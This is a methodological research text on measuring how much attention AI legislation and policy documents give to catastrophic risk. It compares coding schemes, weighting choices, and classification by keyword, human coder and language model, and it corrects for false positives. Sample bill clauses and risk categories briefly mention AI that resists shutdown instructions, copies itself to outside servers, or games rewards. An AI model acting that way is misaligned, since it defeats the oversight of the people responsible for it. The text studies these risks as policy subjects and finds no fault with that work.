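In single-label coding, every document gets one main topic. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Public Laws Codebook* assigns each law "one and only one content code". The codes come from the project's list of 21 major topics and 220 subtopics (*CAP Topics*). The Policy Agendas Project's *General Coding Guidelines and Major Topics and Subtopics* tells coders to choose the predominant policy area. For example, a mental health program for returning veterans belongs under mental illness rather than veterans' affairs. Dee and Garlick (2024) follow the same convention in their automated classification of legislation.

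Single-label percentages add up to 100, so one topic's share can rise only if another's falls. This makes them convenient for studying whether one subject crowds out another. But they leave out subjects that take up only a few clauses of a bill about something else. For example, a defense bill with one clause on human override of AI would count only as defense.

Multi-label coding records every topic a document covers, so the topic percentages usually add up to more than 100. In May 2024, the median AGORA document had eight labels, and one had 43. Pham and colleagues sorted 1,759 bills into seven overlapping groups, whose totals add up to 2,166, or 123% of the bills. In Hung and colleagues' study, the percentages for 24 risks add up to 384%, so the average document mentions almost four of them.

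Dividing by the number of labels instead of the number of documents brings the total back to 100%, but the result is each group's share of labels, not of documents. Pham and colleagues' largest group, on synthetic content and generative AI, contains 542 bills, which is 31% of the bills but 25% of the labels. Anyone who quotes either figure should give the denominator.

Multi-label coding can also overstate attention, since a passing mention gets the same label as a whole chapter. Graded scores reduce this problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a policy emphasizes each of five goals, including national security and civil rights. AGORA's segments allow a simpler graded score. If 2 of a bill's 20 segments concern catastrophic risk, its score cᵢ could be 0.1 instead of 0 or 1.

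### Forty bills and four weightings

A hypothetical legislature considers 40 AI bills in a year. Thirty are four-page bills on deepfakes, one is a 40-page binding law on frontier models, and nine are ten-page bills on subjects such as schools and research. Five bills pass: three on deepfakes, the frontier-model law, and one that spends $95 million on computers for universities. The frontier-model law provides $5 million for enforcement, and the deepfake laws cost the government nothing.

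| Subject | Bills | Pages | Enacted laws | Public spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 30 | 120 | 3 | $0 |
| Frontier models | 1 | 40 | 1 | $5 million |
| Other AI subjects | 9 | 90 | 1 | $95 million |
| Total | 40 | 250 | 5 | $100 million |
| **Share on frontier models** | **2.5%** | **16%** | **20%** | **5%** |

Counting bills is the best way to measure what legislators choose to propose, but it gives every bill equal weight. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own study, where a narrow document counts as much as a major executive action.

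Page counts are a better guide to how much detail legislators have worked out. Length is also easy to measure. *Study of the Parliamentary Passage of Legislation*, an older comparative project, recorded the number of pages and clauses in each bill. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) used a version of AGORA with 947 documents divided into 7,893 segments, about eight per document. But long definitions add pages to a bill, and a one-sentence ban can matter more than 50 pages of reporting requirements.

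Someone who wants to know which rules are in force should count enacted laws. But there are only five, so a single law can change the result a lot. If the frontier-model bill had failed, the catastrophic-risk share would have dropped from 20% to zero. A researcher could also give a binding duty more weight than an order to write a report, but there is no obvious way to decide how much more.

Spending shows where a government commits its resources. The Salem Center's *Coding Congressional Budget Office Bill Scoring Reports* describes a project to extract the budget effects of bills from more than 10,000 official estimates and link them to data on policy topics. Net budget effects make awkward weights because a bill that raises revenue can have a negative weight. They also leave out most of the cost of regulation, which falls on companies.

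Weighting by reach, meaning how many people or organizations a law affects, would suit a question about who has to change their behavior or who benefits. But reach is hard to define. The frontier-model law might bind five companies whose products millions of people use, so its weight could be very small or very large, depending on whether one counts the companies or the users.

The result also depends on how the researcher builds the corpus. If the 30 deepfake bills were 15 pairs of companion bills, merging each pair would reduce the corpus to 25 documents and raise the frontier-model share to 4%. If the frontier-model law had passed as part of an omnibus law and the researcher had split its provisions into eight documents, the share would be 8 of 47, or 17%.

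Researchers usually weight documents equally because this method needs only the list of documents and is easy to replicate. Weighting by importance would require judging which policies matter, and people who disagree about catastrophic risk disagree about that. Equal weights aren't neutral either. Carvão and colleagues argue that every framework for analyzing policy contains value judgments, and that its designers should make them visible.

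Simple arithmetic shows when the choice of weights matters:

weighted share = unweighted share × (average weight of documents on catastrophic risk / average weight of all documents)

In the example, the average bill has 6.25 pages and the frontier-model law has 40, which is 6.4 times as many. Multiplying 2.5% by 6.4 gives the 16% in the table. If bills on catastrophic risk were about as long as other bills, counting pages would barely change the share. A study that uses equal weights can show how much length matters by reporting the average length of all bills and of bills on catastrophic risk.

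## Classifying policy texts by keyword, human coder and language model

Once a researcher has chosen the definition, corpus and weights, each text still needs a score, cᵢ. Keyword searches, trained human coders and large language models can all assign scores, and all make mistakes. Two numbers describe those mistakes: sensitivity, the fraction of relevant texts that a method finds, and specificity, the fraction of irrelevant texts that it leaves out. A search that finds 27 of 30 bills on catastrophic risk has a sensitivity of 0.90. If it also leaves out 95 of every 100 other bills, its specificity is 0.95.

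### Keyword searches

A keyword search needs a dictionary, a list of words and phrases that signal the category. The researcher usually starts with terms from the category's definition and adds phrases from documents that clearly belong to it. A program counts the hits in each document and marks the document as a match if it reaches some minimum, often a single hit. The researcher then reads some of the matches and non-matches, revises the list and runs the search again.

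Some invented examples show what can go wrong:

| Search term | Irrelevant text that matches | Relevant text that doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| "existential threat" | AI search summaries are an existential threat to local newspapers. | Developers must be able to shut down a model that resists instructions. |
| "catastrophic" | Insurers may use AI to estimate catastrophic flood damage. | Sellers of synthetic DNA must screen orders for pathogens that customers designed with AI. |
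| "loss of control" | Driver-assistance software must prevent loss of control on ice. | Developers must report any model that copies itself to outside servers. |

Adding keywords to a search finds more of the relevant texts but usually brings in more irrelevant ones too. The two kinds of error can cancel out. If 30 of 1,000 bills are relevant, a search that misses 20 of them and wrongly includes 20 others gives the right share, 3%, even though two-thirds of its matches are wrong.

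The result also depends on how much text the program searches at once. In the University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, the data scientist Ajda Pretnar Žagar describes a study of speeches in the British Parliament from 2015 to 2022. A search for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" found 1,025 speeches. Many politicians had mentioned AI only in passing, for instance in a list of new technologies, so the rest of the speech was often about something else. Pretnar Žagar therefore kept only the sentences that mentioned AI, but then repeatedly had to return to the full speeches to understand them.

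A keyword search for catastrophic AI risk can match irrelevant speeches or miss relevant ones. If the program looks for "AI" and "catastrophic" anywhere in a speech, it will match a speech on catastrophic flooding that mentions AI once. If both words have to be in the same sentence, it will miss "AI is advancing quickly. The results could be catastrophic."

Changing the search partway through a study can create a false trend. For December 2022 to April 2024, Pretnar Žagar used a different source and collected 501 speeches from debates with AI in the title. A new group of sentences about AI's risks appeared, which Pretnar Žagar connects to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. That explanation is plausible, but some of the increase could come from the new selection method, because a debate about AI gives speakers more time to discuss its risks than a debate about hospitals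 does.

The same study grouped sentences by similar wording, which requires no dictionary. Pretnar Žagar set the number of groups at four because text rarely separates neatly. With so few groups, a subject that makes up 3% of the sentences would probably not get a group of its own.

Anyone can repeat a keyword search and get the same result. Keyword searches work best for terms with only one meaning, such as the name of a particular law.

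### Human coders

Human coders can recognize a relevant passage however it is worded, but they need a codebook to apply the same standard as one another. An entry in AGORA's codebook can contain a definition, a sample passage, exceptions and keywords. For harm to physical health, the keywords include "injury", "disability" and "public health". Annotators use these words as cues to look more closely, whereas a keyword search would count them automatically.

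Coders usually train by labeling the same practice documents separately and discussing the differences. The researcher then clarifies the codebook wherever the coders misunderstood it. Two people independently code at least a sample of the real documents so that the researcher can measure how often they agree.

Independent coding matters because someone who sees a colleague's label may hesitate to change it. AGORA's validators see the first annotator's labels, so Arnold and colleagues used two separate pairs for their reliability test. AGORA's staff also take turns as annotator and validator, so one person's habits don't always affect the same stage.

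In Franklin (2026), *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a single coder scored 21 governance documents on 29 risks, using a scale from 0 to 3, and the average score was 0.64. Without a second coder's scores, a reader can't tell how many of the 609 judgments another person would have made differently.

### Why agreement statistics mislead when a category is rare

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of documents that two coders label the same way. It is nearly always high for a rare category, since the coders agree about all the documents that obviously don't belong. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this:

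κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If two coders each flag three of 100 bills, they would agree by chance on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or about 94%, of the bills. Chance agreement is then less than six percentage points below perfect agreement, so one or two bills can change kappa substantially. The table also includes Gwet's AC1, which Arnold and colleagues reported.

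| Bills that both coders flagged | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |

If each coder had flagged half the bills instead, 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. A couple of borderline cases can therefore produce a low kappa for a rare category.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. Its estimate of chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of documents that the coders flag. This is small when the category is rare, so AC1 stays close to the simple percentage agreement. In the last row it is 0.94 even though the coders flagged no bill in common. The most informative figures to publish are the number of bills both coders flagged and the number each flagged alone.

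Arnold and colleagues chose statistics for highly skewed data because most labels apply to few documents. Besides the AC1 of 0.83, they reported a Guilford's g of 91.4. The 91.4 is probably the plain percentage of agreement, because Guilford's g equals 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the observed agreement, and can't exceed AC1 for the same yes-or-no decisions. In that case, the pairs disagreed on about 139 of 1,617 decisions (77 labels for each of 21 documents). The 0.83 may be Guilford's g, since 2 × 0.914 − 1 is about 0.83.

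These averages provide little evidence about any single rare label. If 3% of documents concern catastrophic risk, a random set of 21 has a 53% chance of containing none. In that case, both pairs could get a perfect score by never applying the label. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two coders with the same flawed codebook can make the same mistake.

### Language models and the MIT pilot

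In LLM-assisted coding, a researcher gives a language model the document, the codebook's definition and a list of permitted scores. The model returns a score, often with a reason or a supporting passage. The researcher turns the scores into zeros and ones and compares a sample of them with labels from human coders.

The wording of the question affects how a language model classifies a text. When the AI company Imbue used GPT-4 to analyze public comments on AI policy, its researchers first asked what concerns each comment raised, but found yes-or-no questions more reliable. A human coder can also check the answer to a question like "Does this bill require measures against loss of control?" more easily than a free-form summary.

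*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) began the largest project to classify AGORA's documents this way. According to CSET, whose researchers took part, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents from several US jurisdictions. Hung and colleagues explain that the test considered cost, how consistent the ratings were, and whether humans and models generally agreed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best, and the team used it to classify more than 950 documents.

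CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an expanded version in April, with more than 1,000 documents. A piece of the same title in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven reported that the team had also replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident. A difference between the pilot's results and the later ones could therefore come from the new method.

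The model gives each document one of these scores for each of 24 risks:

| Score | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No coverage | The document doesn't mention the risk. |
| 2 | Minimal coverage | It mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, and describes no specific measures. |
| 3 | Good coverage | It explicitly describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. |

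Hung and colleagues calculate breadth from the documents that score 2 or 3, and depth from the fraction of those that score 3. The choice of cutoff greatly affects the count. For AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, 38 of their 684 federal documents score 2 or 3, but only 10 score 3.

Some documents don't fit any of the three descriptions. A one-sentence ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons describes a specific measure, so it should not get a 2, but it is too short for a typical 3. A long report that explains a risk without proposing any measures is also hard to place. The top category on Franklin's scale requires enforcement mechanisms as well as provisions, so a law with detailed procedures and no penalties could get the highest score from the MIT model and only the second highest on Franklin's scale.

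The MIT rubric also requires a document to address the risk itself. For example, a bill that creates an oversight board doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains governance language, and recommends treating the scores as "indicative of broad patterns". According to learnbydoingwithsteven, phrases such as "risk management" can lead the model to assign the governance-failure category.

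Hung and colleagues also swap two definitions in an appendix, printing the one for fraud and scams under the heading for cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa. This may be only a printing mistake, but anyone who copied the appendix into a new codebook would classify biological weapons as fraud.

### The available agreement figures

Neither CSET's announcement of the pilot nor Hung and colleagues' description of it gives agreement figures. The closest figures come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which used the same 24 risk categories to classify reports of AI incidents rather than policy documents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents separately, then agreed on a consensus. The researchers compared eight models' classifications with that consensus.

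On the 24 categories, some models scored about one incident below the human baseline. In a sample of ten, one incident changes the score by ten percentage points, so the difference means little.

For scales with a natural order, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the human reviewers was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act. The low agreement on severity matters because any definition of catastrophic risk that sets a minimum scale of harm requires a similar judgment.

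Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. After the researchers clarified the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every classification task. The researchers had developed the clarifications using the same ten incidents, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. They plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to test this.

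The human baseline is easier to reach than it sounds because it measures how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, while the models' scores measure agreement with the consensus. If the reviewers initially agreed on six of ten incidents and settled each of the other four by adopting one reviewer's answer, they would match the consensus on eight incidents on average. A model that matched it on six would equal the human baseline but do worse than the average reviewer.

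Language models can also give different answers to the same question. When the researchers ran each model three times, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, and Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Rerunning a study with an inconsistent model could change the share even with the same documents and prompt.

### Why six documents are too few

Six documents can show whether a model understands the task, and scoring each one on 24 risks gives 144 scores to compare. But each risk has only six scores. If 3% of documents concern catastrophic risk, six random documents have an 83% chance (0.97⁶) of including none, in which case the test can't measure sensitivity.

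The test would provide little evidence about specificity either. If all six documents were irrelevant, a model that wrongly flags 39% of irrelevant documents would have a 5% chance of correctly excluding all of them (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a false-positive rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a researcher would need to test the model on about 59 irrelevant documents without a single error.

Comparing five models adds another difficulty. Even if all five were equally accurate, one would probably come out ahead on six documents by luck.

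Sensitivity is harder to measure because relevant documents are scarce. Estimating a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within ten percentage points takes roughly 35 relevant documents. If 3% of the corpus is relevant, a random sample would need almost 1,200 documents to include that many, about the size of AGORA in spring 2026. It is better to oversample documents that are likely to be relevant and correct for this in the calculation.

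The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* reports that a systematic validation study is still under way. In the meantime, the team uses spot-checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool. These checks don't give an error rate unless the checkers select documents at random or record how they chose them.

### How false positives inflate a small share

Even a fairly accurate classifier can greatly exaggerate the share of documents in a rare category. Suppose 60 of 2,000 documents, or 3%, concern catastrophic risk, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The model would be expected to flag 54 of those 60 documents and 97 of the other 1,940, which would put the estimated share at about 7.6%.

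| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 97 | 151 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 1,843 | 1,849 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

The model flags 151 documents, so the observed share is 7.55%, more than twice the true share. Only 54 of the 151, about 36%, are about catastrophic risk. The model wrongly flags only a small fraction of the irrelevant documents, but there are so many of them that the 97 wrongly flagged documents outnumber the 54 correct ones.

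In general, if p is the true share:

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the relevant documents that the model finds, and the second is the irrelevant ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

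In the example, this is (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0255 / 0.85, which is 3%.

The correction works only if the researcher knows the error rates well, especially the specificity. Here is how the same observed share of 7.55% changes if the sensitivity stays at 0.90:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | −0.5% |
| 0.93 | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 3.0% |
| 0.97 | 5.2% |

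A negative share is impossible, so a researcher who got the result in the first row would know that the assumed specificity is too low or that chance has distorted the observed share. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter less. With specificity at 0.95, raising sensitivity from 0.80 to 1.00 lowers the corrected share only from 3.4% to 2.7%.

False positives also make real trends look smaller. If the true share doubles from 3% to 6%, the observed share rises from 7.55% to 10.1%, an increase of only about a third. If researchers switch to a model with a specificity of 0.97 while the true share stays at 3%, the observed share falls from 7.55% to 5.6%. A chart that combined the two models' results would show a decline in attention that never happened.

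Classification errors distort the measured shares of common subjects much less. With the original error rates, a true share of 40% gives an observed share of 39%. If 40% of documents concerned cybersecurity and 3% concerned catastrophic risk, the true ratio would be about 13 to 1, but the model's classifications would give about 5 to 1.

### How accurately language models code similar texts

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) provides an extreme example of false positives inflating a measured share. It used a language model to label mentions of AI in companies' annual reports, and a human annotator labeled 474 of the same mentions. The model had tagged 40 of these as describing harm, and all 40 tags were wrong, so its raw output put the share at 8% when the true share was zero.

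The model did better on more common labels. The researchers reported recall (the fraction of relevant texts that were flagged) and precision (the fraction of flagged texts that were relevant).

| Label | True cases | Precision | Recall | Flagged texts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of AI | 147 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.70 |
| Risk from AI | 101 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

The last column is recall divided by precision. An uncorrected count would overstate mentions of adoption by about 70% and mentions of risk by about 18%, although the model missed very few of either.

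The model was less reliable at identifying the kind of risk. Its average Jaccard similarity with the human coder, which is the number of labels both chose divided by the number at least one chose, was 0.73 for broad types of mention but 0.33 for ten categories of risk. Measuring the share of attention devoted to catastrophic risk depends on telling those categories apart.

These figures also depend on a single annotator. The researchers reviewed every case where the annotator and the model disagreed, but this can't correct mistakes that both made.

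*A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to study congressional hearings. The program checks three sentences at a time for an argument. When two overlapping groups of sentences both qualify, it keeps the one with the higher confidence to avoid counting the same argument twice. On benchmark tests, the models scored 80–86% for detecting arguments and 71–78% for identifying which side an argument took.

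Those percentages are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. An F1 score from a benchmark may not apply to a corpus where the category is much rarer. If half the texts are relevant, a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.92. In the corpus where 3% are relevant, the same model has a precision of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.51.

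The validation texts should also resemble the texts in the study. For its GPT-4 analysis, Imbue recruited 406 people, who labeled 929 submissions, and used 18 submissions as a more carefully checked reference set. The researchers left submissions of more than 2,000 characters out of the human labeling to spare participants the long reading, so the human labels can't be used to check how the model handles long submissions. Many laws and national strategies are far longer than 2,000 characters.

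Knowing who wrote a text may also bias a model's label. A model might read the same sentence as a warning about extinction when it comes from an AI safety group and as ordinary regulation when it comes from a government department. Spitale (2025) tested for a similar effect by having four language models evaluate 4,800 statements on social and political subjects while varying the stated source, which produced 192,000 assessments. A policy researcher could run a smaller version of this test by removing or swapping the names on some documents and checking whether the labels change.

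### Correcting model labels with a hand-coded sample

A researcher doesn't have to choose between a model's large but biased count and a small set of accurate human labels. Several methods combine them. *Design-based supervised learning*, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, relies on a random sample in which the researcher controls each document's chance of selection. In a simplified form, it replaces each label with a corrected value:

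ỹᵢ = ŷᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ)(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the model's label, yᵢ is the human label, and πᵢ is the document's chance of being in the sample. Rᵢ is 1 if the document is in the sample and 0 otherwise. A document outside the sample keeps the model's label. For a document in the sample, the formula corrects any error in the model's label and gives the correction extra weight, because the document also represents others that nobody checked. The average of the corrected values over all documents is an estimate of the share that isn't biased by the model's errors.

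The basic version of prediction-powered inference takes the model's share for the whole corpus and adds the average difference between human and model labels (human minus model) in a random sample. Suppose a model flags 7.55% of a corpus of 2,000 documents as relevant. A researcher codes a random sample of 400 by hand and finds 12 relevant documents (3%), while the model flagged 30 of the same 400 (7.5%). The model's share was 4.5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for the corpus is 7.55% minus 4.5 points, or 3.05%.

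For a rare category, though, this simple correction can be less precise than using the human labels alone. The model's many false positives vary from sample to sample and add noise to the estimate. Later versions of prediction-powered inference reduce this problem by giving less weight to unreliable model labels.

A researcher could get a better estimate, still reading 400 documents, by checking all 151 flagged documents and a random 249 of the 1,849 others. Suppose 54 of the flagged documents and one of the others are relevant. That one represents about 7.4 documents (1,849 / 249), so the estimated total is 61.4, or 3.07% of the corpus.

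| Method, with 400 documents coded by hand | Estimated share | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, without the model | 3.0% | 0.8 points |
| Random sample, correcting the model's share | 3.05% | 1.0 points |
| All flagged documents and a sample of the rest | 3.07% | 0.3 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. It is much smaller for the last method because the researcher reads nearly all the relevant documents. The upper end of the range is still uncertain because the estimate of missed documents is based on finding just one. Reading only the flagged documents would be a mistake because it would remove every false positive but give no information about what the model had missed.

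*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* tested the full method on 18 text-classification tasks from the social sciences. The estimates had little bias, and the margins of error contained the true value about as often as they should. The method is meant for studies where avoiding bias matters more than minimizing the typical error. It assumes the whole corpus is available from the start, so a researcher using a growing archive such as AGORA would have to work from a single dated release or keep sampling the new documents.

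All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the coders disagree about whether a bill on model theft concerns catastrophic risk, the calculation will reproduce whatever rule the codebook gives them.

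## US federal bills, laws and agency documents

In September 2026, Hung and colleagues published a count of the risks covered in 684 federal AI documents and compared it with a survey of experts. The documents came from AGORA and include bills, laws, regulations and executive orders whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Much of the corpus concerns the government's own work. National security comes up in 415 documents (61%), other public administration in 392 (57%) and finance in 93 (14%).

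In the table below, a mention is a score of 2 or 3 on the MIT scale, good coverage is a score of 3, and depth is the percentage of mentions that score 3. The first three risks are closest to catastrophic risk, and the others are more familiar subjects of AI policy.

| Risk | Mentions | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (5.6%) | 10 (1.5%) | 26.3% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 (5.8%) | 32.5% |
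| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 (7.0%) | 42.9% |
| Security of AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 (10.7%) | 22.0% |
| Privacy | 184 (26.9%) | 48 (7.0%) | 26.1% |
| Discrimination | 87 (12.7%) | 37 (5.4%) | 42.5% |

AI pursuing its own goals is the closest match to the narrow definition. Its share is 1.5% when only good coverage is counted and 5.6% when every mention is counted.

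Almost nine times as many documents mention system security as mention AI pursuing its own goals, but the latter are slightly more likely to describe detailed measures. The 26% of them with good coverage is a fragile figure because it represents only ten documents. If a second reader downgraded two of those, it would fall to 21%.

These figures partly support both sides of the dispute about neglect. Segerie complained that officials are busy with bias, and more than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals. But more documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, so the comparison reverses under a wider definition of catastrophic risk. Some present harms are also rare in the corpus. Environmental harm, including data centers' energy use, has 38 mentions, the same number as AI pursuing its own goals, and only two documents give it good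 coverage. Inequality and worsening jobs have 36 mentions, and the concentration of power has 21.

None of the three categories matches catastrophic risk exactly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines "AI pursuing its own goals" to include any conflict with ethical standards, as well as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Such a system may still be easy to switch off. Its weapons category includes ordinary malware and lethal autonomous weapons. Because the corpus has so many defense provisions, some of the 112 documents in that category could be about military drones or routine hacking. Adding the three categories therefore gives a generous version of the middle definition.

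### Bounds on the combined share

The three counts add up to 273, but a document that mentions two of the risks appears in two of them. Hung and colleagues' tables count each risk separately and don't show the overlap. They do give a minimum and a maximum:

max(a, b, c) / N ≤ combined share ≤ (a + b + c) / N

Here a, b and c are the numbers of documents that mention each risk, and N is the number of documents in the corpus. The share is smallest, at 18.0% (123 documents), if every document that mentions either of the other two risks also mentions dangerous capabilities. It is largest, at 39.9% (273 documents), if no document mentions more than one of the risks.

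If the three risks were statistically independent, the expected share would be 1 − (646/684)(561/684)(572/684), or about 35%. The true share is probably lower because the categories overlap by definition. Dangerous capabilities include weapons development, cyber-offense, deception and self-replication, so a bill that requires tests for help with biological weapons could easily receive both the capabilities and weapons labels.

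The same calculation for discrimination gives a range that overlaps with the one for catastrophic risk. The documents include 87 that mention discrimination and 84 that mention a separate category, AI that works less well for some groups of people. Between 12.7% and 25.0% of documents therefore mention at least one of the two. As a result, we can't tell from the published totals which subject gets more mentions when both are defined broadly.

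A researcher with the full data could find the exact figure by counting how many of the 684 documents score 2 or 3 on any of the three risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has an online viewer that shows the scores of particular documents, but its published summaries list only the most and least covered risks, not the overlap among these three. In April, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) wrote in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, which describes a new tool for exploring the initiative's datasets, that downloadable data was still in development.

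Counting mentions instead of documents avoids the overlap problem. The 24 risks have 2,628 mentions in total, and the three catastrophic risks account for 273 of them, or 10.4%. For good coverage, the figure is 98 of 796, or 12.3%. These shares are exact, but they depend on how the taxonomy divides the subject. Splitting system security into three categories could add mentions to the total and lower the catastrophic-risk share, even if the documents stayed the same.

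The appendix to Hung and colleagues' study swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons, which also makes the weapons count uncertain. The study's headings number fraud 4.2 and weapons 4.3, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative currently does, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, lists fraud as 4.3 in its copy of the taxonomy. The mix-up may come from these two versions of the numbering. The weapons count of 112 is correct if the mix-up affected only the definitions, but if it also affected the data, the correct count is 160, with good coverage in 62 documents.

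| Measure | Complete overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention, as printed | 18.0% | 39.9% |
| Any mention, if the counts are swapped | 23.4% | 46.9% |
| Good coverage, as printed | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Good coverage, if the counts are swapped | 9.1% | 16.4% |

Either version could fit the corpus. It is so heavy on national security that it might well mention weapons more often than fraud, but scams and deepfakes are also popular subjects for bills. Looking up the stored scores of a few bills that deal only with scams would show which column holds the model's fraud scores. The 1.5% for AI pursuing its own goals is the same in both versions.

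### How the study's limits affect the estimate

Hung and colleagues list several limitations: they exclude general laws, give every document the same weight, and rely on a language model's labels.

Including general laws would lower the share for AI pursuing its own goals, since laws written without AI in mind can't address that risk. With 100 general laws added, the ten documents with good coverage would make up 1.3% of the corpus instead of 1.5%. The share for weapons would rise only if more than 16.4% of the added laws dealt with cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Adding laws on pathogens and nuclear material would raise it, while adding the many general rules on finance and health care would lower it.

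Giving some documents more weight than others could raise a small share a lot but lower it only slightly. For example, one major executive order might count as much as 20 ordinary documents. If it is one of the ten with good coverage of AI pursuing its own goals, the share rises from 1.5% to 4.1% (29/703). If it is one of the other 674, the share falls only to 1.4% (10/703). The share would fall much further only if a large part of those 674 documents got extra weight.

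Errors in the model's labels could have the largest effect. As the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned, the model tends to overstate coverage. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of irrelevant documents for AI pursuing its own goals. It would then be expected to flag about 34 of 684 documents even if none of them were relevant, and it actually flagged 38. If the model finds 90% of the relevant documents, correcting for its errors gives these results:

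| False-positive rate | Corrected share of documents mentioning AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 5.1% |

With the same 5% error rate, the share for system security would change only from 48.5% to 51%.

There is some evidence that the false-positive rate can be much lower than 5%. The model applied the "AI welfare and rights" label to none of the 684 documents. If it wrongly applied that label 0.5% of the time, the chance of no false positives would be only about 3%. However, the rate probably varies by risk. Few documents contain anything that resembles AI welfare, but many discuss human oversight, and a model could mislabel routine oversight rules as measures against AI that pursues its own goals.

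Governance failure shows how much the rate can vary. In Hung and colleagues' count, it has good coverage in 107 documents, more than any other risk. But in an older version of its map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model classified governance failure too unreliably to support any conclusion about how common it is. The team has since revised its prompts, but privacy and system security are still safer comparisons for catastrophic risk than governance failure.

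The model flagged only 38 documents for AI pursuing its own goals, so one person could check them for false positives in a few days at most. Finding the relevant documents it missed would be more work, since they could be anywhere among the other 646.

### Laws that Congress has passed

The 684 documents include many proposals that never became law. The Emerging Technology Observatory looked only at enacted provisions, using labels from human annotators. Its 147 documents are largely sections of defense acts. Most of them order studies, assess the effects of AI, fund research or training, or bring officials and experts together. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems.

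The observatory found that about twice as many provisions directly address risks as directly address harms. This ratio doesn't measure the balance between catastrophic risk and present harms, because in AGORA's labels a risk is a property of a system and a harm is its consequence. A provision on biased software used by a government agency today could count as addressing a risk, and one on injuries from future autonomous weapons could count as addressing a harm.

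Hung and colleagues' counts resemble the observatory's ranking, which puts security first and reliability second. In their counts, system security has the most mentions, and lack of capability or robustness, the closest category to reliability, comes third, just behind governance failure. Both analyses draw on AGORA and share many documents, so they don't provide independent evidence about Congress. The similarity suggests that the language model recognizes common subjects much as human annotators do, but it provides little evidence about how well the model recognizes rare ones.

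These results make it hard to interpret any claim about how much attention federal policy gives to "safety". AGORA's safety label, the third most common in the enacted provisions, covers far more than catastrophic risk. The MIT taxonomy's use of the word is even more misleading. One of its seven domains is called "AI System Safety, Failures, & Limitations" and includes robustness, transparency, dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. Robustness alone has 261 mentions, so at least 38% of the federal documents mention something in this domain, and the figure could be as high as 87% if the categories don't overlap. The same data can therefore support two very different statements:

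- At least 38% of federal AI documents mention an AI safety problem.
- Only 1.5% give good coverage to AI pursuing its own goals.

A reader who takes "safety" to mean preventing loss of control would be badly misled by the first statement.

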